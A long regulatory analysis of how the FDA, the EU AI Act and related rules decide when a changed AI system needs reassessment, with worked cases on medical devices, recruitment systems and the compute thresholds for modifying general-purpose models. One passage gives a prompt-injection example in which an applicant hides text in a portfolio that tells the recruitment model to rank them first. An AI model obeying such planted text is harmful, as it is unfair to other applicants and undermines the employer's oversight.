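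The FDA's comparison of each update with both the original and the latest version keeps sensitivity from gradually falling below 87%. But if an early update raises sensitivity to 96%, later versions could decline to 93.5%, 91% and then 88.5% and, sampling noise aside, still pass both comparisons, as long as each also reduced false alarms. Testing against every earlier version, which gave Feng and colleagues better control, would reject the 91% version because it is five points below the best one. A manufacturer could write that stricter rule into its own plan.

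In the FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the software to improve sensitivity. Sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, but the manufacturer finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan doesn't list this change and contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission.

Testing against the original pass marks would not have revealed the new ability, because both measured scores were unchanged. The FDA's scenario depends on the manufacturer noticing the ability and wanting to make a claim about it. The case would be harder if the manufacturer noticed it but made no claim, particularly if nurses discovered the early warnings themselves and began to rely on them.

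Other examples show that the FDA's baseline covers much more than the model's weights. One is software that helps primary-care providers assess photographs of skin lesions. According to Brown and Szewczyk, its manufacturer could use a plan to support more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification. Adding thermal images or offering the software directly to patients would need a new submission. Offering it to patients need not change the model, but patients may not recognise an implausible answer.

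### Fibresolve, an update made under a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases, and if scans are inconclusive they may need to remove lung tissue surgically, which carries some risk of death. The first version analysed only computed tomography (CT) scans. It reached the market through the De Novo route in 2024, and its authorisation included a change plan.

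Its manufacturer, IMVARIA, then built a second version under the plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the change and the test. The new version combines the original network with a vision transformer, a network of a different design that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out after a full breath). If those details are missing, the software uses the original model.

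The company added a network and three inputs, which is a bigger change than routine retraining. It didn't need a new application because the plan specified the change and the tests. The plan required the updated device to meet the same targets as the original, with sensitivity above 30% and specificity (the share of other patients it clears) above 80%. The updated device also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on each measure, with a margin of 10 percentage points.

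Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients at two US medical centres. Of these patients, 83 had the disease and 217 had another lung condition. The diagnoses were unusually reliable because surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of patients. The most clinically relevant subgroup was the 137 patients with thin-slice scans of diagnostic quality.

| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
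|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Specificity | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Version 2 met the non-inferiority test. Across all 300 patients, the confidence interval for the change in sensitivity was −1.2 to +9.1 points, and for specificity it was −0.5 to +3.7. Both lower limits are far above the test's margin of −10.

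The evidence that version 2 is better is weak. In the full group, it detected three more patients with the disease and correctly cleared three more without it. In the thin-slice group, the gain in sensitivity came from a single patient. The two versions disagreed on only 10 of the 300 patients, and the reported totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvements modest and say they are not statistically significant. Under the plan, the company had to prove that the update did no serious harm, and it did so.

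A ten-point margin is generous for a device that starts at 41% sensitivity, because a ten-point drop would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to detect. The plan tied the margin to the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, so the more uncertain that performance was, the worse the next version could be and still pass. This update did not need that allowance, but the next one might.

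Because both versions analysed the same scans from the original patients, the company could detect a small difference between the versions without recruiting thousands of people. But the source data dated from 2005 to 2018, so the results can't show how the software performs on today's patients and scanners. The new inputs also didn't help with the hardest cases, patients whose lung function was still good. Both versions detected only 11.8% of those who had the disease.

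At least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with IMVARIA. The full architecture and training procedure are proprietary, so outside researchers can't rebuild the update and check it. Under the plan, the manufacturer was mainly responsible for checking the update and had to meet conditions the FDA had accepted in advance.

### How many manufacturers use plans

Few manufacturers have used such plans. Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis and colleagues searched FDA databases and found 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

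Carvalho and colleagues had found plans for only 15 of the 1,016 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024. If their count is comparable with the later one, the number nearly tripled in a year. They found 53 devices with plans in total, so most were not AI devices.

Dabek and colleagues also examined which parts of the plans were public. A list of modifications was public for about 90% of plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were public for only 72%, so for more than a quarter of the plans, a hospital could not find the full outline in public records. The FDA did not necessarily authorise incomplete plans, because public documents can omit material that the agency saw, including trade secrets.

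Hospitals need that outline to tell whether a change in the software's behaviour is a planned improvement or a fault. Among the plans that covered notification, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% used a notice in the software's interface and 30% used direct correspondence, with some using several methods. Revised instructions are easy to overlook, particularly if the software updates itself and looks the same afterwards.

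Nobody has established why use is so low. Dabek and colleagues call it a possible "missed opportunity" and think that unidentified barriers remain, although companies with different levels of experience have had plans authorised. One plausible barrier is that, while its first product is still waiting for permission to go on sale, a manufacturer has to design tests for changes it may never make. The FDA may also authorise a device after the manufacturer withdraws a deficient plan, so a company in a hurry can drop the plan to speed up the process. The 5.4% figure also includes companies that did not intend to change their models and so had no need for a plan.

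### Other countries and the proposed EU reform

Regulators outside the United States have taken up the idea. In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published five guiding principles in *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (MHRA, 2023). Under these principles, plans should be "focused and bounded", which Med-Tech News explains as describing specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. Risk should also guide how plans are designed and used.

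A wider group, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), finished its own document, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), in August 2026. It also has five principles. A plan should be bounded, be based on risk, rest on evidence gathered throughout the product's life, be transparent to users, and take account of that whole life from design to retirement. The plan's three parts are nearly the same as the FDA's, with slightly different names. The document covers all medical device software, not only AI, but unlike the US statute it doesn't extend to other devices, as Al-Faruque (2026) points out in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

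Agreement on principles leaves a lot for each country to decide. The IMDRF document creates no legal requirements and doesn't specify which changes are acceptable. Some countries may not accept plans at all, and others may allow small revisions to a plan without a new authorisation. A manufacturer that sells the same software in several countries could therefore be allowed to release an update in one but not in another, and would then have to maintain two versions or wait for the slowest regulator.

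In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change plans to EU device law as part of a larger revision of the Medical Device Regulation. Under the present rules, an update to an AI device may count as a significant change and require a new conformity assessment, in which the manufacturer shows that the product meets the legal requirements. For most devices above the lowest risk class, this involves an independent organisation called a notified body. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) report in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the documentation and cost often lead manufacturers to sell static models. Under the proposal, a manufacturer could submit a change plan with its device and later make the planned changes without a new authorisation. The EU AI Act already has a similar exemption for changes that a provider determines in advance.

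The proposal was still before the EU's legislators in late August 2026. Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but think they solve only part of the problem, because a manufacturer can list only the changes it can foresee. Developers of innovative AI often can't predict what they will want to change in two years. Experience in the United States also suggests to them that a plan's flexibility in practice depends on what the regulator will accept. One author works for Philips, which makes medical devices, and another for a law firm, so they may be more alert to the drawbacks of review than to its benefits, but they are right that a plan can cover only the changes a manufacturer foresees.

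That limit would be hard to remove without defeating the purpose of a plan. A regulator can consent to a change in advance because it can examine the proposed tests. If the plan covered changes that nobody had thought of, the regulator would be consenting without evidence of their effects. The FDA declines to include most changes of medical use in a plan for the same reason, since it would struggle to assess their safety beforehand. Freyer and colleagues make the more modest proposal that EU authorities define the evidence, monitoring and reassessment triggers that apply when software changes outside an agreed plan.

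They also criticise the reform for leaving out agentic and orchestrating AI systems. One of their examples is an agent that consults a database such as PubMed, a large index of medical research. The database grows every day, so the agent's answers can change even if the manufacturer changes neither the model nor the wrapper. A plan could specify how to retest such an agent periodically, but it could not list in advance the papers that will be added to the database.

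### Conditions that make the method work

The patient monitor and Fibresolve each have one manufacturer that controls the updates, holds the test data and can stop a release. This matters because the manufacturer does most of the checking, and a regulator needs some confidence in the company it trusts with later decisions. Changes under a plan have to go through the company's quality system, which is its formal procedures for designing, testing and recording its products. The FDA must refuse premarket approval if the manufacturing controls don't meet the required standard. For a 510(k) device, it may withhold clearance if failings in those controls could seriously endanger health.

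The intended use is also narrow. An alarm for unstable patients in intensive care has a known setting, trained users and a limited set of inputs, so the manufacturer can list plausible changes and work out which patients to test them on. Because the use is narrow, the manufacturer could also tell that predicting future instability was a new function. It would be much harder to tell whether a change added a new function to a general assistant that answers questions, writes programs and books appointments.

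Both products also have measurable endpoints. Doctors can establish whether a patient became unstable or had pulmonary fibrosis, so the company can count errors and compare versions. The reference diagnosis can be uncertain, and FDA asks manufacturers how they will handle that, but a five-point fall in sensitivity still has a definite meaning. A manufacturer could measure particular failures of an agent with access to a hospital's email and payment systems, but no comparable score exists for all the harm the agent might do.

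The method is hardest to apply to changes made by someone other than the manufacturer. The FDA asks manufacturers whether their software must work alongside other equipment and whether its output will affect other devices, so a manufacturer can test the connections it expects. Plans can also include local adaptations, which differ between hospitals, and IMDRF suggests that such a plan describe how the manufacturer and the hospital will work together. A hospital could then supply local data or approve an installation while the manufacturer remained responsible for the result.

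Suppose a hospital connects the patient monitor's alarm to its own scheduling agent, which moves nurses between wards without human approval. A false alarm that used to waste a few minutes of a nurse's time can now leave another ward short of staff, and one faulty sensor could do this repeatedly overnight. The monitor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same as in the approved tests. The decision path begins when a manufacturer considers a change, but here the manufacturer may not know that anything has changed.

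## High-risk systems in the EU: what counts as a substantial modification

Unlike the FDA's decision path, the change rule in the EU AI Act can apply no matter who changes a system, including a hospital or an employer, but it covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. It is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

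The customer-service assistant that issues refunds falls into neither category, so this rule would not apply even if the retailer removed every human check on the assistant's payments.

High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. Before the first sale or use, the provider carries out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets them. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the result counts as a new system under the Act and needs a new assessment.

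### The definition, condition by condition

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* reproduces the wording. The definition covers only changes made after the system goes on the market or into service.

It can be hard to tell when an update moves from development to deployment. Software companies often send a small share of live users to a new version and compare the results. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that such a trial could count as development of the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts most testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, it has a separate procedure for real-world tests, which requires a registered test plan and the informed consent of the people involved.

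To count as a substantial modification, a change must also be one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The baseline is therefore the assessed system plus any future changes the provider wrote into that assessment.

Finally, the change must have one of two effects. The first is an effect on the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. The wording does not require the system to become worse or to fail a requirement. On a broad reading, a retrained model with better accuracy would qualify, because accuracy is one of the requirements. A narrower reading would cover only changes that put the earlier evidence of compliance in doubt. Schnurr's suggested criteria are closer to the narrow reading. They cover new functions that bring new or greater risks, and *significant* effects on performance or on properties such as bias and robustness.

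Alternatively, the change may alter the system's *intended purpose*. This is the use the provider intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A claim in a brochure can therefore help define what the provider has to assess.

This part of the definition is awkward to apply when a customer puts the system to a new use, because the original provider's documents stay the same. The Act deals with this by making a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider, and the purpose that firm intends is then the one that counts.

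The new assessment is often less demanding than it sounds. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems for which an outside body may be involved. The provider of a recruitment system, for example, does the assessment itself. It may also be able to reuse much of the old evidence, since EU product guidance does not require new tests of aspects that a modification does not affect.

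### Changes fixed in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A recruitment system might adjust its rankings each night in response to recruiters' feedback. The provider could document which parts of the ranking may change, by how much, and how the provider will detect a fall in accuracy. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

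The exemption resembles the FDA's change plans, but the Act gives far less detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) observes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the changes. This leaves unclear whether a provider can write only that it will "retrain periodically to improve accuracy", or must give details such as the data sources, the tests and the minimum score for each group of patients.

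Until standards exist, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. This is cautious, and its effect depends on what the provider recorded. Retraining that raises sensitivity from 91% to 92% alters the recorded performance if the documentation gives only the 91% figure, but arguably not if it gives a tested range of 88% to 95%. Providers that follow this approach therefore have good reason to record ranges and gather evidence for them.

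It is also unclear how far providers can exempt changes by planning them in advance if the system does *not* keep learning after release. Many AI products work this way, with the provider training each new version before releasing it. Article 43(4) mentions only systems that continue to learn, which suggests that planned changes to other systems are not exempt. But the definition in Article 3(23) excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system keeps learning.

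Judging by the text, the second argument seems stronger, and Schnurr appears to accept it. In one of his examples, a provider recalibrates a hospital risk model under a change plan declared in advance, and he thinks this would probably not be a substantial modification. But "foreseen" is a weak requirement, because a provider can foresee that it will replace a model without having tested any replacement. If foreseeing a change were enough, systems that do not keep learning would oddly face a looser standard than systems that do. A careful provider would meet the Article 43(4) standard when documenting planned changes to either kind of system.

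### The Blue Guide and the Cyber Resilience Act

The idea of a substantial modification is older than the AI Act. The European Commission's "Blue Guide", a 2022 notice on how to apply EU product rules, uses it to decide when an altered product legally counts as a new one. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, defines the term similarly to the AI Act.

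| | Blue Guide | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Those under EU product rules generally | Connected devices and software | High-risk AI systems |
| Effect of the change | Different performance, purpose or type, *and* a new kind of hazard or a higher level of risk | Compliance with security requirements affected, *or* a different intended purpose | Compliance with high-risk requirements affected, *or* a different intended purpose |
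| Role of foresight | Change not foreseen in the first risk assessment | Guidance looks at whether the first risk assessment covered the new risk | Change not foreseen or planned in the first conformity assessment |
| Legal force | Guidance only | Binding, with non-binding guidance | Binding, with guidance promised |

Under the Blue Guide, the altered product must also be supplied or put into service again. The most important difference, though, is that the Blue Guide counts a change of purpose as a substantial modification only if it adds a hazard, while under the AI Act an unforeseen change of purpose is enough by itself, even if the new use is safer. The Blue Guide also treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, which would be a sensible starting point for AI systems too.

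The Commission has done more to explain the Cyber Resilience Act's test. Its draft guidance tells manufacturers to consider each software update individually. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers may ask whether the update introduces new threat vectors (routes for an attack), enables new attack scenarios, or changes the likelihood or impact of scenarios they already identified. They also check whether the original risk assessment covered those risks.

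According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, adding a language to an app's menus would not generally be a substantial modification. But Prighter's *Recital 39* gives a new input element as a possible substantial modification, because the manufacturer must now make sure that the app handles whatever users enter. This applies even if the manufacturer ships the new feature together with a security fix. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* says the finished guidance, published on July 27, 2026, contains 67 practical examples across all its topics.

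Schnurr recommends this method for the AI Act, but not its thresholds, since AI systems can also do harm through bias or poor human oversight. The method would suit changes to the deployment wrapper, because an assessor who looks for new routes to harm will notice a new tool even when the model's weights are the same. For example, if a recruitment system starts letting applicants upload a portfolio, an applicant could hide text in the file that instructs the model to rank them first. This is much the same problem as the new input element in the recital.

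### Six changes to a recruitment system

Schnurr's main example is a system that a retailer buys to screen job applications. The vendor has assessed it for ranking applicants against a competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department later also uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records. The department then adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends who would fit the job.

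Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover it. Promotion is a separate listed use in Annex III, nobody trained or validated the model on the new data, and video analysis is a new function. Attendance records could also lead the system to mark down people who had been ill. The retailer could reply that it is still ranking people for jobs in the same company against a list of skills. That argument might succeed if the vendor had defined "candidates" to include employees and had tested the system on them, but it would be unlikely to cover the video analysis.

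**Wider job coverage.** Suppose instead that the retailer keeps to outside applicants and adds no data or features, but uses the system for every job it advertises. The software and the listed purpose, recruitment, are unchanged. However, the intended purpose includes the context of use, and the vendor assessed the system for entry-level retail roles. A profile that works for shop assistants may rank accountants badly. Schnurr considers the threshold unclear when a purpose expands within a single listed use. If the vendor's documents specify entry-level jobs, there seems to be a good case for a new assessment.

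**Routine retraining.** The HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. This is ordinary maintenance, since the new data are of the same kind and the model may become less accurate without them. If every round required a new assessment, firms would probably retrain less often. But retraining can make a model more accurate for one group and less accurate for another. Suppose a fifth of applicants are over 50, and accuracy starts at 80% for everyone. If retraining raises it to 84% for younger applicants and lowers it to 74% for older ones, overall accuracy rises to 82%, and a firm that tracks only the overall figure would miss the decline for older applicants. The case against a new assessment is therefore much stronger if the vendor planned the retraining and set a minimum score for each group.

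HR changes the scoring weights, which set how much each factor counts towards the ranking, and lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist. It uses settings that the vendor supplied and does not change the code or the training data. The vendor arguably foresaw the change, because it built the controls.

However, the vendor may have foreseen that customers would change the settings but not tested the combinations they might choose. Ten weights with five positions each give nearly ten million combinations (5¹⁰). Some could be discriminatory. For example, a heavy weight on unbroken employment would disadvantage many parents. With the lower cut-off, fewer people face automatic rejection, but recruiters have less time for each application and may rely more on the system's ranking. A vendor could avoid much of the dispute by limiting the range of each setting and testing the extremes.

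A vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside its product with a newer version that significantly changes predictive accuracy. Accuracy is one of the legal requirements, and a new model can make different mistakes even when it makes fewer. Khan and Saeed discuss a similar medical case, in which a supplier retrains its foundation model and a triage system's rankings shift without any action by the hospital. They would treat this as a substantial modification and plan for a return to the last validated version until the new assessment is done.

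The vendor's best reply is that it planned for model replacements and specified the tests each one must pass. Schnurr agrees that whether a replacement counts as a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated. But no one can describe a model that does not yet exist, so the plan depends on the quality of its tests. Tests that measure only ranking accuracy will not show that a new model is easier to manipulate.

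Schnurr mentions access to external tools as a change that may affect compliance. Suppose the retailer lets the system search the web for information about applicants and send rejection emails without a recruiter's approval. The model's score on the vendor's original test stays the same, but the searches could bring in information about an applicant's religion or health, and no one can correct a mistake before a rejection is sent. These changes affect data quality, security and human oversight, so the case for a new assessment is strong.

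The opposing argument is that the system's purpose, choosing among applicants, has not changed, and that many tools are harmless. A calendar tool that books interviews after a recruiter has picked the candidates adds little risk, but the retailer would have to assess it if every new connection required a new assessment. Whether a new assessment is needed should depend on which data the tool can access and what the system can do without permission.

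The EU's rules for high-risk systems are the most encouraging case for dealing with changes made by other firms, because the definition of a substantial modification refers to changes to an AI *system*. It can therefore cover tools and orchestration that a customer adds to an unchanged model. It can also cover a larger inference budget, if that affects accuracy or another requirement. Schnurr suggests that official guidance list changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the organisation using the system, including changes to human oversight. A retailer that told its recruiters to stop checking the system's rejections would then have a reason to consider a new assessment, even though it had not edited any software.

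### The incentive to assess broadly

In several of these cases, whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends on what the vendor wrote in its first assessment. A vendor that describes its product as ranking "candidates for employment and promotion in any role" leaves much more room for later changes than one that names entry-level retail jobs. Schnurr calls the scope of the assessment a strategic choice because it determines in advance who will have to reassess the system. Customers are more likely to go beyond a narrow scope, and may then become providers themselves.

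A vendor that claims its system works for every job and every kind of candidate should have data and tests that cover them all, and it must meet the legal requirements for all those uses. If it does this properly, a broad assessment benefits everyone, because the vendor knows the system best and its customers don't each have to repeat the work.

The vendor might widen the wording without widening the tests, since it is easy to write a sentence such as "we foresee that customers will connect additional tools". The FDA examines a manufacturer's change plan before authorising it, but a recruitment vendor in the EU assesses its own system, so the authorities may not look at the evidence until something has gone wrong. The word "foreseen" would be useful as a limit only if it meant that the provider had identified the kind of change, assessed its risks and set conditions for it.

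Schnurr is more concerned about the opposite error, reading "substantial modification" too broadly. He argues that this would discourage firms from improving their systems, and that routine changes should normally remain outside the rule. His paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and other members of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. Such firms would benefit from a lenient test, although CERRE states that these members bear no responsibility for the contents. The argument still has force, because firms also need to correct biased or insecure systems quickly.

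### Small changes and connected systems

Treating single updates leniently makes it easier for changes to accumulate. The retailer might extend its system from shop assistants to supervisors, then warehouse staff, then head office. It might also retrain the model four times and adjust the weights every month.

The definition refers back to the *initial* conformity assessment, so a firm cannot treat last month's configuration as the assessed one merely because nobody objected to it. This helps to prevent the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. But the definition also uses the singular, "a change", so a firm can argue that no single change affected compliance. The text does not state whether an authority may consider the changes together.

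Schnurr proposes a periodic check on whether a series of smaller updates adds up to a substantial modification. He notes that the benefit must be weighed against the extra work for firms. That work might be modest for a well-run provider, which could keep a list of changes and rerun its original tests on the current version once a year. It would also need new tests for any capabilities added since then, such as web search.

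Connected systems present a harder problem. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors for surgical patients. The first estimates each patient's risk before the operation, the second advises on the dose of anaesthetic, the third warns ward staff when a patient deteriorates, and the fourth helps to allocate beds. The third system warns staff earlier about patients whom the first rated as high-risk, and uses looser thresholds for the others to spare staff unnecessary alarms.

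The vendor of the first system then recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. If an elderly patient's rating falls from high to low as a result, the ward system applies its looser threshold and may sound the alarm later than it would have before the change. The ward system's vendor tested the thresholds with the old ratings.

Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification. The first system's vendor made an approved improvement, and nobody changed the second system. Yet the care of some patients has changed, possibly for the worse. Schnurr finds it "not obvious" where the modification has taken place or who should be responsible for it. A rule that assesses systems one at a time does not easily cover a risk that comes from the connections between them. The hospital is probably best placed to notice such a risk, since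 it connected the systems, but it may not know how the first vendor's ratings have shifted.

### When a changed system is still the same system

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Andrea Ferrario argues that these disputes rest on unstated ideas about identity. He separates the question of whether a system remains the same over time from the question of whether two systems in use at the same moment count as the same. The Act's concept of substantial modification offers a way to approach the first question. Ferrario finds no test in the Act that an auditor could apply to the second, and says the Act mostly leaves it to sector-specific rules.

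His example is an emergency department that uses AI to sort patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains the model every night for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation, which shows what would have had to be different for a patient to get the other priority. During this time, the hospital's engineers also make changes, which the provider does not oversee.

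Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. But clinicians find that explanations for different patients have become almost interchangeable, which makes them useless in conversations with families. Many want a full reassessment. The provider has also licensed the system to twelve institutions. If the others have not made the same local changes, test results or incident reports from one hospital may no longer apply to the rest.

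Ferrario proposes to identify a system by its function, the requirements it must meet to work properly in its setting, and how well it meets them over time. In the hospital example, the fairness constraints and the new explanations change the requirements. Unless the provider had determined those changes in advance, the result would be a different system, even if its accuracy stayed stable. The proposal would help the clinicians because they could point to a written requirement for useful explanations.

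The proposal still requires judgement. Ferrario would summarise performance against all the requirements in a single level, so a gain in one area can hide a loss in another, such as the fall in accuracy for applicants over 50. If the level had to stay exactly the same, almost every retraining would produce a new system. Someone must decide how much variation to allow, and the provider and the regulator may well disagree. Ferrario's more practical recommendations are for providers to state the intended purpose precisely enough to test, and to report performance in a standard form that allows comparison between versions and hospitals.

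### The amended timetable and the missing guidelines

These rules do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending European Union regulation, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2, 2028. It did not change the wording of Articles 3(23) and 43(4).

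A system already on the market when the Act's requirements begin to apply generally comes under the Act only if its design undergoes "significant changes" from that date. A vendor that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

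A recital to the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This equivalence fits older systems awkwardly, because they have no conformity assessment under the Act in which the provider could have foreseen later changes. The exemption for older systems gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements. A recruitment vendor that replaced its model in January 2028 might have to bring the whole system into compliance, while a competitor that kept an older and less accurate model would not.

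Official guidance could resolve many of these questions. Article 96 of the Act obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced in January that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and the Commission does not appear to have published them by early December.

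Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development, so a vendor preparing its first assessment for December 2027 has to decide for itself how much detail to give about a planned change.

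## Compute thresholds for firms that modify a general-purpose model

The rule on substantial modification covers only high-risk systems, and part of it depends on a system's intended purpose. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks and go into many products, so it has no single purpose against which to judge a change. The EU AI Act regulates these models separately and imposes duties only on their providers. It does not specify when a firm that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) address this mainly by comparing amounts of training compute.

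### The one-third rule

A downstream firm becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Systemic risk* is the Act's term for large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that the most capable models could cause and that could spread through products built on them. The indicative threshold for a significant change is a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

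A firm that can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. For other general-purpose models, the firm uses a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text.

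The fallback is usually stricter than the real threshold. Suppose a firm spends 10²³ FLOP on fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the firm knows the original figure, it can calculate that its share is 2%, far below the limit. If it doesn't, the fallback applies, and the firm probably becomes a provider because it has used three times the fallback amount. The original developer can prevent this problem by publishing how much compute it used to train the model.

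A firm that becomes a provider must document its modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. It does not have to document the original model again. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The firm must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

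By contrast, however much the original provider trains the model after the first large training run, the result remains the same model in law, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out in comparing the draft and final guidelines. The provider of a systemic-risk model must still assess later versions, because its duty to assess risk is continuous. But treating later versions as the same model can delay the start of a provider's duties. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the European Commission accepts that this period may also cover a new release if it is built on an old training run.

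### One model, three kinds of change

The guidelines accept the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 10²⁵ FLOP.

If a downstream firm retrains all the parameters on *D′* new tokens, its share is 6*PD′*/6*PD*, or *D′*/*D*. For ordinary fine-tuning, the firm therefore exceeds the threshold if it trains on more than a third as much data as the original developer did, which here is about 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would have treated firms that modify large models more harshly.

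| Change by a downstream firm | Training compute | Share of the original | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 33 billion tokens | 10²³ FLOP | 0.3% | No |
| Four rounds of further training | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, 1.6 × 10²⁵ in total | 13% each, 53% in total | No for any single round; yes if the rounds are added |
| An agent program with new tools and no training | None | 0% | No |

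The firm in the first row could repeat its fine-tuning 100 times before it reached the threshold.

The second row is uncertain because the passages on downstream firms refer to "the modification" and contain no rule for adding up successive ones. If each round used the previous version as its baseline, the same amount of compute would count as a smaller share each time, because each version has more training behind it. There is a decent argument for adding the rounds together. The Commission counts compute cumulatively when it assesses whether a model has systemic risk, and includes the training behind any weights the model started from. If the rounds were counted separately, a firm could also avoid the rule by dividing a project into stages. But if four different firms each carried out one round, it would be hard to justify holding the last one responsible for the others' modifications.

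A related gap appears near the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If a firm adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ to train, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, enough for the modified model to be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. But the firm has added only 22% of the original compute, less than the one third that would indicate it had become the modified model's provider. An authority could argue that crossing the 10²⁵ threshold is itself a significant change in systemic risk.

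When the Commission wrote the rule, it expected few modifications to reach one third of the original model's training compute. At least one firm seems to have far exceeded that threshold since. Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with openly available weights. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes continued training on a code-heavy mix of data, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) in an imitation of Cursor's product. According to Digital Applied (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model. Cursor's share would then be about three times the original compute, or nine times the threshold.

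Cursor did not disclose the base model when it launched Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that the base model became known only after Kimi employees examined Composer 2. An outsider who doesn't know that a model was built on another one can't calculate what share of the training the modifier did.

### Which inference compute counts

The third row of the table depends on how the Commission defines training compute. For every model, the Commission counts operations that directly contribute to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, it also counts some inference, such as the compute used to generate training examples that are not publicly accessible, including examples the developer discards. It does not count testing or failed experiments whose only benefit is what the staff learned.

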